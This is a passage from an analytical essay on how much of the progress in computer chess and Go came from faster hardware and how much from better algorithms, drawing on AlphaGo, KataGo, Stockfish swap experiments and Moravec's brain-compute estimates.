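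The table supports this less well than it seems to. If chips double in speed every two years, those of 2005 were about 32 times slower than those of 2015. A cluster of 176 chips from 2005 would have been about as fast as five or six from 2015, which gives AlphaGo a rating of about 2860, just below Fan Hui's. A large cluster in 2005 could therefore have run the program at nearly professional strength if the trained networks had been available. A cluster of 176 chips from 1995, each about a thousand times slower than a 2015 chip, would have been slower than a single GPU from 2015.

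We also can't tell from the table how much of AlphaGo's lead over other programs came from its methods. With one GPU, AlphaGo rated about 250 points above Crazy Stone, or roughly one amateur dan rank, and with two it rated about 800 points above. Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and wouldn't have benefited from GPUs. DeepMind didn't test Crazy Stone or Zen on a large cluster, so nobody knows how much of the gap more processors would have closed.

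### Computing for play and computing for training

The table omits training, the part of the work that took the most computation. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's networks on 50 GPUs, with about three weeks of learning to imitate human players, a day of self-play and a week on the value network. That comes to 1,450 GPU-days, or about four years on a single GPU. Generating the 30 million games for the value network may have taken another GPU-year, assuming 200 moves a game and 5 milliseconds a move.

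These figures support Brundage's inference better. The month of training on 50 GPUs would have taken two and a half years on 2005 chips and about 80 years on 1995 chips. These estimates count only the final run of each stage, and DeepMind presumably needed many experiments to find settings that worked.

Later versions widened the gap between the hardware used for playing and for training. AlphaZero played on a machine with four TPUs, which VentureBeat compares to a workstation with several high-end graphics cards. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), AlphaZero's main training run for Go used 5,000 TPUs for several days, or about 41 TPU-years. Four TPUs would have needed about ten years to do the same training.

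A forecast based on playing speed leaves out the computation needed for training. Deep Blue did nearly all of its computing during games because people had supplied its chess knowledge, so its builders could ask when a machine would search enough positions in three minutes. A program that learns also needs someone to pay for its training computation before its first serious game. Someone who could afford only four chips and wanted to finish AlphaZero's training in three days would need chips about 1,250 times faster. If chip speed doubled every two years, those chips would arrive about 20 years after a four-chip machine was fast enough to play at that level.

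Buying more chips speeds up training more easily than it speeds up the search for a move during a match. Time for each move is limited, and the parts of a single search have to share their results. Self-play games are independent of one another, so thousands of chips can play them at the same time. Tian, Zitnick and colleagues estimated in *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF* that one GPU would take 15.5 years to play the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. At that rate, DeepMind needed the equivalent of about 1,900 such GPUs.

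#### AlphaGo Zero in OpenAI's figures

In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated the total computation behind well-known AI systems. Its unit was the petaflop/s-day, a day's work at 10^15 operations a second. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that trained on two GPUs for five or six days, the calculation is:

2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 33% utilisation ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

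AlphaGo Zero, the largest system in OpenAI's 2018 comparison, used about 1,860 petaflop/s-days of training compute, 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with an increase of this size.

The computation used in the largest training runs doubled about every two years until 2012, and every 3.4 months after that. The 300,000-fold increase from 2012 to AlphaGo Zero amounts to about 18 doublings, which at the older pace would have taken 36 years, until 2048. OpenAI attributed the faster growth partly to better chips but mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. A forecaster who extrapolated only the price of computing would have missed the growth in both the number of chips used at once and spending.

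AlphaGo Zero was expensive, but not extraordinarily so for a company of Google's size. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated its cost at roughly $10 million. The final run would have cost $35 million at the public TPU rental price of $6.50 an hour, but Carey guessed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of that. This gives about $3 million for the final run, or $3 million to $10 million including earlier experiments.

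### Neural networks in Go before AlphaGo

People had tried for two decades to make neural networks learn Go, following the example of TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which had reached master level through self-play by 1994. TD-Gammon used temporal-difference learning, in which a program adjusts its evaluation of each position toward its evaluation of the next one. Over many games, the final results come to influence the evaluations of earlier positions.

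In the same year, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski applied this method to Go. Dahl's program Honte followed in 1999, and Enzenberger published another network in 2003. All three played only at weak kyu level, and only on small boards. In 2008, Sutskever and Nair trained convolutional networks to imitate expert moves, the approach that succeeded in 2014 with much larger networks.

*Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (McCluskey, 2017) quotes four reasons that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave for why the technique had generally disappointed people. Datasets were thousands of times too small, and computers were millions of times too slow. Researchers chose poor starting values for the weights and used the wrong non-linearity, the function that each unit of the network applies to its total input. A faster computer alone would not have fixed the last two problems, but both need only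 small changes to a program once somebody knows about them.

In the 1990s, then, the hardware would have been inadequate even if researchers had known AlphaGo's complete method. The method would have been useless to Schraudolph's group, because training would have taken them 80 years. The learning rule for AlphaGo's self-play stage dates from 1992, but Monte Carlo tree search dates from 2006. A method that needed less computation might have worked earlier than AlphaGo's did, and later programs show how much less it could have needed.

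### How the cost fell

DeepMind cut the cost of playing first. Silver and colleagues ran four versions of AlphaGo in one tournament with five seconds per move:

| Version | Processors during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3144 |
| Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5185 |

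In two years AlphaGo gained about 2,000 rating points while going from many machines to one. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) chart the rated power of its chips, which fell from more than 40,000 watts to about 10,000 with the change to TPUs, and then to a small fraction of that. They attribute the earlier reductions to hardware and the more recent ones to algorithms. Part of the reduction came from moving computation from play into training, since a better network needs less search. The strongest AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself before the tournament that measured its rating.

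Training costs fell later, mostly because of work outside DeepMind. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street wrote KataGo, which starts from random play and learns from its own games, as AlphaGo Zero did. After 19 days of training on about 27 GPUs, it was stronger than Facebook's ELF OpenGo, winning 239 of 400 games when both programs ran 1,600 playouts per move, a lead of about 70 Elo points. KataGo had used 1.4 GPU-years and ELF OpenGo about 74, on the same type of chip. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would be about $25,000 compared with $1.3 million.

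Wu measured where the savings came from by training the program again without each improvement, for about two days each time:

| Improvement | Training speed-up |
|---|---|
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65 |
| Giving parts of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and endgame shortcuts | 1.55 |
| Mixing long and short searches | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
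| Trying more unusual moves without learning to favour them | 1.25 |

The first improvement gives the network more to learn from each game. AlphaGo Zero's value prediction learned only from who won. If a player lost because a group in one corner died, the network needed many games to learn which part of the board had mattered. KataGo also learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game, so if it misjudges that corner, training corrects its prediction there.

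KataGo mixed long and short searches to meet two conflicting training needs. Learning to predict winners requires many finished games, even if the moves are slightly worse, while learning to predict good moves requires searches long enough to improve on the network's initial predictions. KataGo made a long search on a quarter of its turns, at first with 600 playouts, and a short one of 100 playouts on the rest. It learned move choices only from the long searches, while the short ones let it finish more games with the same computation.

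The six improvements multiply to a factor of about 9, well short of 50. Wu thought the true factor was higher, because several of the techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day tests ended. Better engineering probably explains part of the remaining gap.

A factor of 50 equals nearly six doublings of computer speed, or about eleven years of hardware progress. With KataGo's methods, 2,000 chips from around 2008 could have done in two weeks what 2,000 of Facebook's chips did a decade later. By this estimate, Go had a hardware overhang for several years before AlphaGo, but only an organisation with an enormous cluster could have used it. Wu also started from a method that DeepMind had already shown to work.

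KataGo's users have since put much of the saved computation into making the program stronger. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), its later networks took the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, nearly 30 times as many as the original run. But Wu reports that several people had used KataGo's code to train programs from scratch to strong amateur level within days on a single GPU.

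The savings may not carry over fully to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a project to train a chess program with limited computing power, and treats KataGo as its closest model. It warns that the best division of computation may differ for chess, because a method that helps a program finish more long games of Go may not be the best way to supply a chess program with well-searched positions.

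### Do algorithms follow hardware?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for the importance of computing power in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that methods that can use ever more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge. Chess and Go were two of his main examples. Go fits this argument well, since sampling replaced hand-written rules and self-play then replaced human games.

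KataGo's two Go-specific improvements, the predictions of score and ownership and the special inputs, together made training about 2.6 times faster, so human knowledge of the game still helped. But computers that double in speed every two years provide the same speedup in less than three years. A gain of that size is consistent with Sutton's claim, which was about the long run.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for the power of algorithms. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he pointed out that the program was stronger than earlier versions even though it used no human Go knowledge and had a simpler design. About two years earlier, no Go program had beaten a professional in an even game, and now programs were far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky thought this counted against Robin Hanson,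 who had argued in an earlier debate that AI depends more on accumulated knowledge and specialised parts than on "architecture", the basic design of a system.

The post stresses that AlphaGo Zero used only four TPUs, but it used those to play, and training took vastly more. Yudkowsky did allow that hardware might explain why nobody else could immediately build such a program, because Google's TPUs were not generally available. He also offered DeepMind's expertise as a possible explanation.

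Hanson replied that architecture can matter a great deal in a simple tool with a specific purpose. He compared AlphaGo Zero to earlier general tools, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, which also beat people at particular tasks. Most software solves problems by combining many such tools in complicated ways, so one more good tool is weak evidence of how quickly a system could master everything. Neither he nor Yudkowsky denied that a better design had made a large difference in Go, and they disagreed mainly about what this implies for other tasks.

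McCluskey, who writes about investing and AI, challenged Yudkowsky on Go. He thought people could have found AlphaGo Zero by trial and error with the machine-learning knowledge of 2015 and the hardware of 2020. If so, DeepMind's insight brought the program forward by about three years. Like Brundage, he thought faster computers help by letting researchers run more experiments, and he added that experiments can turn up ideas that work even when theory gives no reason to expect it. His example is the non-linearity on Hinton's list. Theorists had preferred smooth functions, but a function with a sharp corner works better and is still hard to justify in theory. McCluskey counted the insight about starting weights as mild evidence for Yudkowsky's side.

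He also cites Hanson's view that faster hardware probably causes much of the progress in algorithms, since the two have improved at similar rates in several fields. Hanson was more sceptical in his 1998 exchange with Moravec.

KataGo is evidence both for and against McCluskey's view. Wu greatly reduced the computation needed by testing many changes, some borrowed from older programs, a method close to trial and error. But he used fewer than 30 GPUs, while DeepMind had used thousands of TPUs. The hardware for many of these discoveries was therefore available well before anyone made them.

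#### Methods that pay off only at scale

Research on language models suggests another way that progress in algorithms can depend on hardware. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training these models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by training small networks with and without the main inventions of the period. Together, the inventions they tested made small networks only about 8 times more efficient, and the total was still below 100 times after allowing for inventions they did not test.

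They then compared networks of different sizes. The biggest invention was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the training budgets of 2023 and including a few smaller gains gives a total gain of about 3,360 times. Measured in doublings, 88% of that gain comes from the move to transformers and a better balance between network size and the amount of training data, two changes whose benefits grow with scale.

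The total depends on a long extrapolation. The largest network in these tests had 29 million weights, and better settings for the older design might narrow the gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also considers whether better algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, but leaves measuring the effect to future work.

If the finding holds, researchers with slow computers may try a good idea, see almost no benefit and give up on it. KataGo's tests show a similar pattern in Go. The whole-board summaries, the unusual moves and the predicted replies made little difference early in training and more later. Someone with a much smaller budget could easily have rejected all three. Such mistakes would help explain why neural networks for Go attracted so little effort before 2014, although nobody has run the old designs at large scale to check.

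*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a different explanation of the result for language models. Researchers may have developed methods suited to large computers because they expected to have large computers. Similarly, in Go, DeepMind had thousands of TPUs and developed a training method that needed them, while Wu had fewer than 30 GPUs and found ways to train with less hardware. If this explanation is right, hardware influenced which algorithms people looked for, and having less of it would not necessarily have stopped them from sooner finding algorithms that needed less computation.

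## How much progress came from hardware and how much from programs?

Credit for progress in chess and Go is hard to divide between hardware and programs if hardware influenced which programs people wrote. Some researchers have tried to divide it by plotting the ratings of past programs against the computing power they used. Others have run swap experiments, in which a new program plays at an old computer's speed or an old program plays at a new computer's speed.

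### Ratings against computing power

Thompson and colleagues assembled the records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They used games against people up to 2006 and the World Computer Chess Championship after that, because people could no longer compete. For Go, they again used games against people. They worked out each program's rank from its opponent's rank and the handicap, then converted the ranks into Elo points. They found little data on the computers that ran early Go programs, so their analysis of Go starts in 1990.

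For each game they fitted a straight line:

chess rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions searched per second)

Go rating = 1,501 + 246 × log₁₀(billions of arithmetic operations per second)

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31 | 104 |
| Rating points per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Share of the variation in ratings that the line explains | 88% | 49% |
| Typical distance of a program from the line, in points | 180 | 396 |
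| Yearly growth in computing power | 38% | 95% |

The two lines are almost equally steep, but chess programs lie much closer to theirs. The share that a line explains depends on this distance, compared with how widely the ratings spread overall. The spread was similar in the two games, with standard deviations of roughly 520 points in chess and 550 in Go:

chess: 1 − (180 ÷ 520)² ≈ 0.88

Go: 1 − (396 ÷ 554)² ≈ 0.49

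Go programs are more scattered in strength than chess programs, partly because they changed method twice, while nearly all strong chess programs in the period used alpha-beta search. Two Go programs on similar computers might differ by many ranks if one used hand-written rules and the other used Monte Carlo tree search, or if only one had a neural network. Ranks estimated from a few handicap games are also imprecise, which adds to the scatter.

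The two studies also measured computing power differently. The Go study counted only what the computer can do. The chess study used positions searched per second, which double on the same computer if a programmer makes the code run twice as fast. It therefore counted some improvements in programming as computing power, which probably makes the fit look better.

The close match between 242 and 246 is partly a coincidence. Nobody has settled how many Elo points a handicap stone is worth, and a different conversion would have made the line for Go steeper or flatter.

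### Why "explains 88%" doesn't mean "caused 88%"

Computers and programs improved over the same decades, so a plot of ratings against computing power includes the gains from both. Suppose that chess computers become ten times faster every seven years, which is about the real pace, and that the extra speed adds 120 rating points while better programming adds another 120. The plot would show a straight line that rises 240 points for each tenfold increase in speed. Computing power would explain 100% of the variation in ratings but would have caused only half of the progress.

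Thompson and colleagues give two reasons to think that computing power caused the gains. Engineers in the fields they studied run experiments to check that more computing power helps, and the owners of the largest systems kept paying for more of it. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is weaker for chess after 1997, when people began spending less on the computers. Both reasons support the view that speed makes programs stronger, but matches between copies of the same chess program had already established that, and neither reason shows how many of the 242 points come from speed.

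They also ran a stricter test, comparing the change in rating from one program to the next with the change in computing power, rather than comparing ratings and computing power directly. Two trends that merely rise together should mostly fail this test. In Go, a tenfold increase in computing power still went with a gain of 209 points, though it explained only 24% of the variation. In chess, the gain fell to 93 points, with a margin of error that included zero, and computing power explained 3% of the variation.

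The chess result is too noisy to show that hardware didn't matter. The typical error was 1,766 points, about the gap between a club player and the best modern programs. The Go result is stronger, but like the original line, it can't separate the effects of hardware and methods when both change together. AlphaGo introduced far more processors and new neural networks at once, so comparing it with the previous program attributes the whole jump to computing power.

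### A 2016 program on a 1990s computer

A swap experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter can change the speed without changing the program. In the best-known one, from August 2020, Hippke found that a 1994 personal computer was fast enough to match Kasparov.

Hippke simulated computers as slow as those of 1994 by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, could search. Halving that number has the same effect on its play as halving the computer's speed. Stockfish played against slower and slower copies of itself, and against older programs to link the results to known ratings. Hippke then used benchmarks to convert the speeds into MIPS. Stockfish's rating fell to Kasparov's level, about 2850, at 68 MIPS, slightly less than the 70 MIPS that Intel's 486 processor reached at 100 MHz.

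One objection was that Hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory to store positions it had already searched, which was almost unheard of on a 486. Chess programs store these positions to avoid searching them again. Hippke later reported in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) that the size of this store changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points. The program's usual setting of 128 megabytes would have been possible, though uncommon, on computers of the 486 era.

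MIPS were a bigger problem because they are a poor guide to how fast a computer plays chess. In the benchmarks Hippke cited, a 150 MHz Pentium searched about 20 positions a second for each MIPS, and a modern AMD chip searched about 47. An old computer would therefore search less than half as many positions as the modern chip's rate per MIPS would suggest. A factor of two equals about 18 months of progress at the pace Hippke assumed.

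For *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke repeated the experiment and measured speed in positions instead of MIPS. The starting point was a rating of 3302 for Stockfish 8 on a desktop processor that searched 777,000 positions a second. The program had 15 minutes for 40 moves, or 22.5 seconds a move. Hippke then halved the number of positions again and again. A selection of the results:

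| Positions per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 |
| 273,000 | 3030 |
| 136,500 | 2977 |
| 68,300 | 2802 |
| 17,100 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Hippke revised the date of the hardware needed to match Kasparov from 1994 to 1997, and thought the new date was closer to reality. But the published speeds fit an earlier date at least as well. To reach a rating of 2850, the program has to search about 83,000 positions per move, or 3,700 a second at 22.5 seconds a move. Hippke lists a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200 a second.

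When Stockfish's developers released version 11 in 2020, they estimated that it could play level with the human champion on a four-core processor with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. By Hippke's figures, such a processor searches about 7.8 million positions a second, so 7,800 a second would be enough with equal time. That speed also points to a computer from about 1995. Nobody has tested either estimate in games against a champion, and Hippke warns that the match between speeds and years could be off by a factor of a few. The safest conclusion is that an ordinary computer of the mid-1990s was fast enough to play level with the champion if it ran a modern program.

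Modern chess programs can run at the speeds of much older computers. In the forum discussion *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, one participant reports having run Stockfish for years at roughly the speed of a 90 MHz Pentium, most recently using version 7.

#### How large was the overhang?

The programs people had on personal computers did not reach Kasparov's level until about 2006. Chess therefore had a hardware overhang of roughly ten years, which Hippke estimates as a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The factor is smaller on the slowest machines, such as a 386 (the processor before the 486), where a modern program gains less over an old one because neither can search far enough for clever methods to help much.

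The overhang looks far larger when Stockfish 8 is compared with Deep Blue. Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion positions per move to play at about Kasparov's level, nearly 500,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 needs to play at that level. The comparison is loose, because the ratings come from different scales and the two programs do different amounts of work on each position. But even if the ratio is too high by a factor of ten, Deep Blue still examined nearly 50,000 times as many positions. Much of the reduction comes from searching unpromising moves less deeply.

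The experiment also shows that the line from Thompson and colleagues would be a misleading guide to any one program's rating. At 777,000 positions a second, the line gives a rating of about 2500, but Stockfish 8 was rated 3302. Differences between rating scales can hardly account for 800 points, so most of the gap must come from the program.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Hippke also tried the opposite, running an old program on a new computer. The first was Rebel 6, which had a rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium and came from a series that was among the strongest between 1980 and 2005. On a modern computer, it lost all 1,000 games against a recent version of Stockfish with the same thinking time.

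The 1990s program lost all 1,000 games, so the results give only a minimum for the rating gap. If its expected score had been as high as 0.3%, it would probably have won or drawn at least one game, so the gap was almost certainly more than 1,000 points. Even on modern hardware, a 1990s program is far weaker than a modern one.

Hippke therefore compared two versions of Stockfish that were closer in strength, version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much thinking time to match the new one, with a range of 30 to 35. Good processors for under $1,000 became about eight times faster in those years, going from 10 million positions a second to 78 million, so eight years of hardware progress would have closed only part of the gap.

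Hippke also found that the eightfold increase improved Stockfish 3 by 189 points. The two versions are 379 points apart on a rating list that includes many other programs, and 631 points apart in Stockfish's tests against itself, which exaggerate the difference. Since 189 is half of 379 and 30% of 631, Hippke concluded that 30% to 50% of the progress in computer chess came from hardware, and the rest from better programs.

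This division probably gives hardware too much credit. The gaps of 379 and 631 points compare the two versions on equal hardware, so they measure only the improvement in the program. Someone who upgraded both the program and the computer would have gained the 189 points as well:

hardware's share = 189 ÷ (379 + 189) ≈ 33%

or, with the larger gap, 189 ÷ (631 + 189) ≈ 23%

These sums add the two gains together, which is only roughly right because a faster computer helps a strong program less than a weak one. Counting doublings of computing power avoids the use of ratings. The better program was worth 32 times the computing power, or five doublings, and the better computer was worth eight times, or three doublings. Hardware therefore contributed three of the eight doublings, or 38%.

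All of these games were fast, at 30 seconds or less each. Hippke expected the result to hold at slower speeds but didn't test it.

### Why the answer depends on the target

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had prompted both of Hippke's 2021 posts. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Christiano pointed out that progress has three sources: faster computers, better programs, and programs better suited to fast computers. An example of the third is a method for sharing a search among 100 processor cores, which helps a great deal on a large modern computer but would have done nothing for a program on a 486.

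Christiano offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an experiment with two matches that would separate the effects of better hardware and better programs. In the first match, an old program runs on the computers of its day, and the experimenter finds how little computing power a new program needs to beat it. This measures how much programs have improved at the task the old programmers faced. In the second, the new program runs on a modern computer, and the experimenter finds how much computing power the old program needs to keep up. This measures the same improvement plus the new program's benefit from being designed for faster machines.

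Christiano wanted to use Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, for this comparison. He later concluded from Hippke's graphs that a modern program could have won that year with about 50 times less computing power than the winner used. An old program on modern hardware could have won for much less than a thousandth of what the winner's computing cost. A factor of 50 is between five and six doublings and a factor of a thousand is about ten, so hardware contributed nearly two-thirds of the progress or more, measured at the 1995 level of play.

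Better programs appear to have mattered far more than hardware in reaching the 2015 level of chess play. Christiano found that old programs basically can't reach that level, however much computing power they have. The modern program in the comparison was Stockfish 8, which has no neural network, so learning from huge numbers of games doesn't explain the difference.

Strength rises more and more slowly with speed, and it levels off earlier in an old program. Suppose, for example, that an old program has a rating of 2400 on its own computer. The first doubling of speed adds 100 points, and each later doubling adds 10% less than the one before.

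| Target rating | Doublings the old program needs | Computing power it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 0 | 1 |
| 2900 | 6.6 | About 100 times as much |
| 3300 | 22 | About 4 million times as much |
| 3400 | | No amount is enough |

Suppose a new program plays at a rating of 2400 with a fiftieth of the computing power the old program needs, and at 3400 on a modern desktop. The measured improvement in programming then depends on the rating at which the two programs are compared. It is equivalent to a 50-fold increase in hardware at 2400, while no possible increase in hardware would bring the old program to 3400.

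In 1995, a forecast based on the old program's curve would have predicted that a program would reach a rating of 2900 a few years later than one did. For 3400, the same curve would have given a date far too late, or none. Hardware-driven forecasts are therefore most reliable for targets just above what programs can already do.

The level of play at which programs are compared also explains why published estimates disagree. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey that covered both chess and Go, found that gains from better algorithms were typically 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. Hardware's share of the total was therefore between half and two-thirds, which is close to Christiano's result at the 1995 level and well above Hippke's for 2013 to 2021, when programs were already far stronger than people. At the other extreme, a participant in the forum discussion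 *The future of computer chess* claims that a version of Stockfish without a neural network easily beats Fruit 2.1, a program from 2005, with a thousandth of Fruit's thinking time. The post gives no game results, but a figure that large is plausible at a level that Fruit can barely reach.

### What neural networks added to Stockfish

Stockfish's programmers wrote its evaluation function by hand until August 2020, when they added a small neural network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". The program kept its alpha-beta search and used the network to score the positions the search reached. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program can reuse most of its previous calculation, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

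Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, was about 130 Elo points stronger than the one before, according to Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The increase in computer speed that would have matched this gain depends on how many points each doubling of speed adds. It would be two and a half times at 100 points per doubling, or 11 times at the 37 points that version 14 gained when its thinking time rose from one second to two.

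In 2021, Stockfish 14 was at least 400 points stronger than Stockfish 7, a leading program of 2016, so it had gained about 80 points a year. The developers removed the hand-written evaluation entirely in 2024. Each major release since then, including version 18 in January 2026 and version 19 in September, has gained up to 44 to 46 points over the previous one. These figures are only approximate because they come from Stockfish's tests against itself.

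Progress is easier to interpret when measured in computing time. Stockfish's developers say that version 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. The releases were a little over three years apart, so the computing power needed for a given quality of analysis halved about every 15 months, a rate of improvement that processors have rarely matched.

Some of this progress may be due to hardware as well as better programs. Stockfish's network needs little computing power to play, but producing its training data takes a great deal. The network learns from positions that Leela Chess Zero, an open program in the style of AlphaZero, has evaluated with a much larger network. Version 18 used more than 100 billion of these evaluations, and version 19 used hundreds of billions. Nobody could have produced that many on the computers of the 1990s.

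For this reason Christiano wanted to leave out anything a program had learned from more computation than the programmers of its older rival could have afforded. A network may also be harder to run on an old computer. One commenter on Christiano's post says that NNUE needs more memory than a 1997 machine had. In Hippke's 2020 experiment, Leela reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 reached the same level with half the computing power. Neural networks have therefore improved the best programs more on modern computers than they would have on old ones.

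### How much testing does an improvement take?

Stockfish's programmers test each proposed change by having the old and new versions play many games against each other. Volunteers lend their computers for these games through a system called Fishtest. Its records show how much testing went into the program over more than a decade, and *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses them to measure how progress depends on effort.

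One analysis converted Stockfish's rating gains into savings in computing power, counting about 99 points as one doubling. By this measure, the program became 55% more efficient each year, or 33 times more efficient over eight years. This is close to the factor of 32 that Hippke found between versions 3 and 13 by giving the older version more computing time. The agreement is encouraging because the methods differ, although both were applied to the same program. Good desktop processors improved by about 30% a year between 2013 and 2021, so Stockfish improved faster than the computers it ran on.

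The number of tests grew by 23% a year. It is tempting to divide 55 by 23 and conclude that each 1% increase in testing makes the program 2.4% more efficient. Erdil and colleagues instead fitted a model from the economics of research:

yearly growth in efficiency = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

- A is the program's efficiency.
- I is the number of tests per day.
- λ is how strongly progress responds to more testing.
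- β is how much harder progress becomes as the program improves.
- θ is a constant.

Their best estimates are 0.392 for λ and 0.476 for β. The ratio λ ÷ β, which economists call the returns to research effort, is about 0.82. At this ratio, keeping progress at the same percentage rate requires doubling the number of tests each time the program becomes about 1.8 times as efficient.

This is only a third of the 2.4 that simple division gives. Simple division would be right if testing and efficiency had both grown at steady rates for a long time, but Stockfish's efficiency grew unevenly, with a jump in 2020 when the program gained its neural network. If the model is correct and testing keeps growing by 23% a year, the yearly gain in efficiency should eventually fall from 55% to about 19%. A performance-trend forecast that extended Stockfish's past gains would then be too optimistic.

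The estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so the true ratio could be slightly above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work, explains that if AI systems did all the research on their own programs, a ratio above 1 would make progress accelerate even without new hardware, while a ratio below 1 would make it slow down.

The margin of error doesn't cover every reason to doubt the estimate. Erdil and colleagues find good statistical evidence that testing and progress are correlated, but they can't be sure that testing causes the progress, because volunteers may lend more computers when the program is improving quickly. Their conversion also counts every 99 rating points as one doubling of computing power, although the strongest versions gain much less from a doubling. If later rating gains are worth more computing power than the conversion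 allows, recent progress was faster than the 55% average suggests. The data on tests also leave out the work that went into Leela's evaluations.

The number of tests depends partly on hardware, because each test takes many games and faster computers can play more of them in a day. Stockfish 8 can run on a mid-1990s computer, but its programmers chose its features and settings with the help of a testing network that nobody could have assembled in the mid-1990s. Some of the hardware overhang in chess therefore existed only for someone who already had the finished program. A programmer of the time could have used the same search methods, but would have had far fewer games to find out which of them worked.

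### The missing test in Go

Nobody seems to have run a swap experiment like Hippke's for Go. DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on different numbers of processors show how much additional hardware improved one program, and Wu's experiments with KataGo show how much less computation training needs with better methods. Neither measures how an older Go program would do on a newer computer, or a newer program on an older one.

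The closest evidence comes from a commenter on Christiano's post, who says that KataGo holds a rank of 5 dan on the Online Go Server when it runs on a single processor core with one playout per move. In KataGo, a playout is a single calculation by its neural network. The commenter adds that older programs couldn't reach this rank even on large clusters. That may be too strong, since Zen held 5 dan in 2011 on 26 cores, though on a different server whose ranks may not match. Even so, KataGo plays at that level without the large search that Zen needed.

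The commenter credits this to hardware rather than better algorithms, arguing that tree search was old and neural networks had merely become practical. The same result could equally be evidence for better programs, because KataGo beats most amateurs on a single core. The answer depends on how one counts the computation used in training. Once trained, KataGo might well have played strongly on an ordinary 2005 computer, but training the network took vastly more computation than playing with it does.

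A useful swap experiment in Go would therefore need two versions. One would run a trained network on an old computer, to show when a machine could first have played at a given level. The other would limit training to what a laboratory of the time could have afforded, to show when somebody could have built the program. These two dates could be many years apart in Go, but they were probably closer together in chess before 2020, because programmers wrote the evaluation by hand.

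## Do the games support brain-based estimates?

Moravec predicted that affordable computers would match the human brain in the 2020s, and he treated Deep Blue's victory as evidence for his estimate of the brain's computing power. A reliable estimate would let forecasters predict when machines would gain abilities that no machine had yet come close to. Chess and Go offer a way to check whether Moravec's estimate was reliable.

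### From the retina to Kasparov

Moravec started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understand its function unusually well and robot vision programs do similar work. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement:

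1,000,000 detections × 10 images a second × 100 instructions = 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If both do the same amount of computing per unit of size, the brain's computing is equivalent to 100 million MIPS.

Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions for each position they examined. Moravec therefore calculated that Deep Blue, which searched 200 million positions a second, was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. Kasparov had played almost as well as the machine, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov, probably the best player ever, could apply his brain to "the strange problems of chess" with an efficiency of 1/30. Moravec concluded that the match supported his estimate.

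### Which fractions would have counted against it?

Deep Blue's match against Kasparov supplies only the machine's speed. Dividing that speed by any estimate of the brain's computing power gives some fraction, and nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess, so the fraction couldn't be checked. Moravec judged 1/30 plausible after he knew the result, so the match is evidence for his estimate only if he would have rejected some other fractions.

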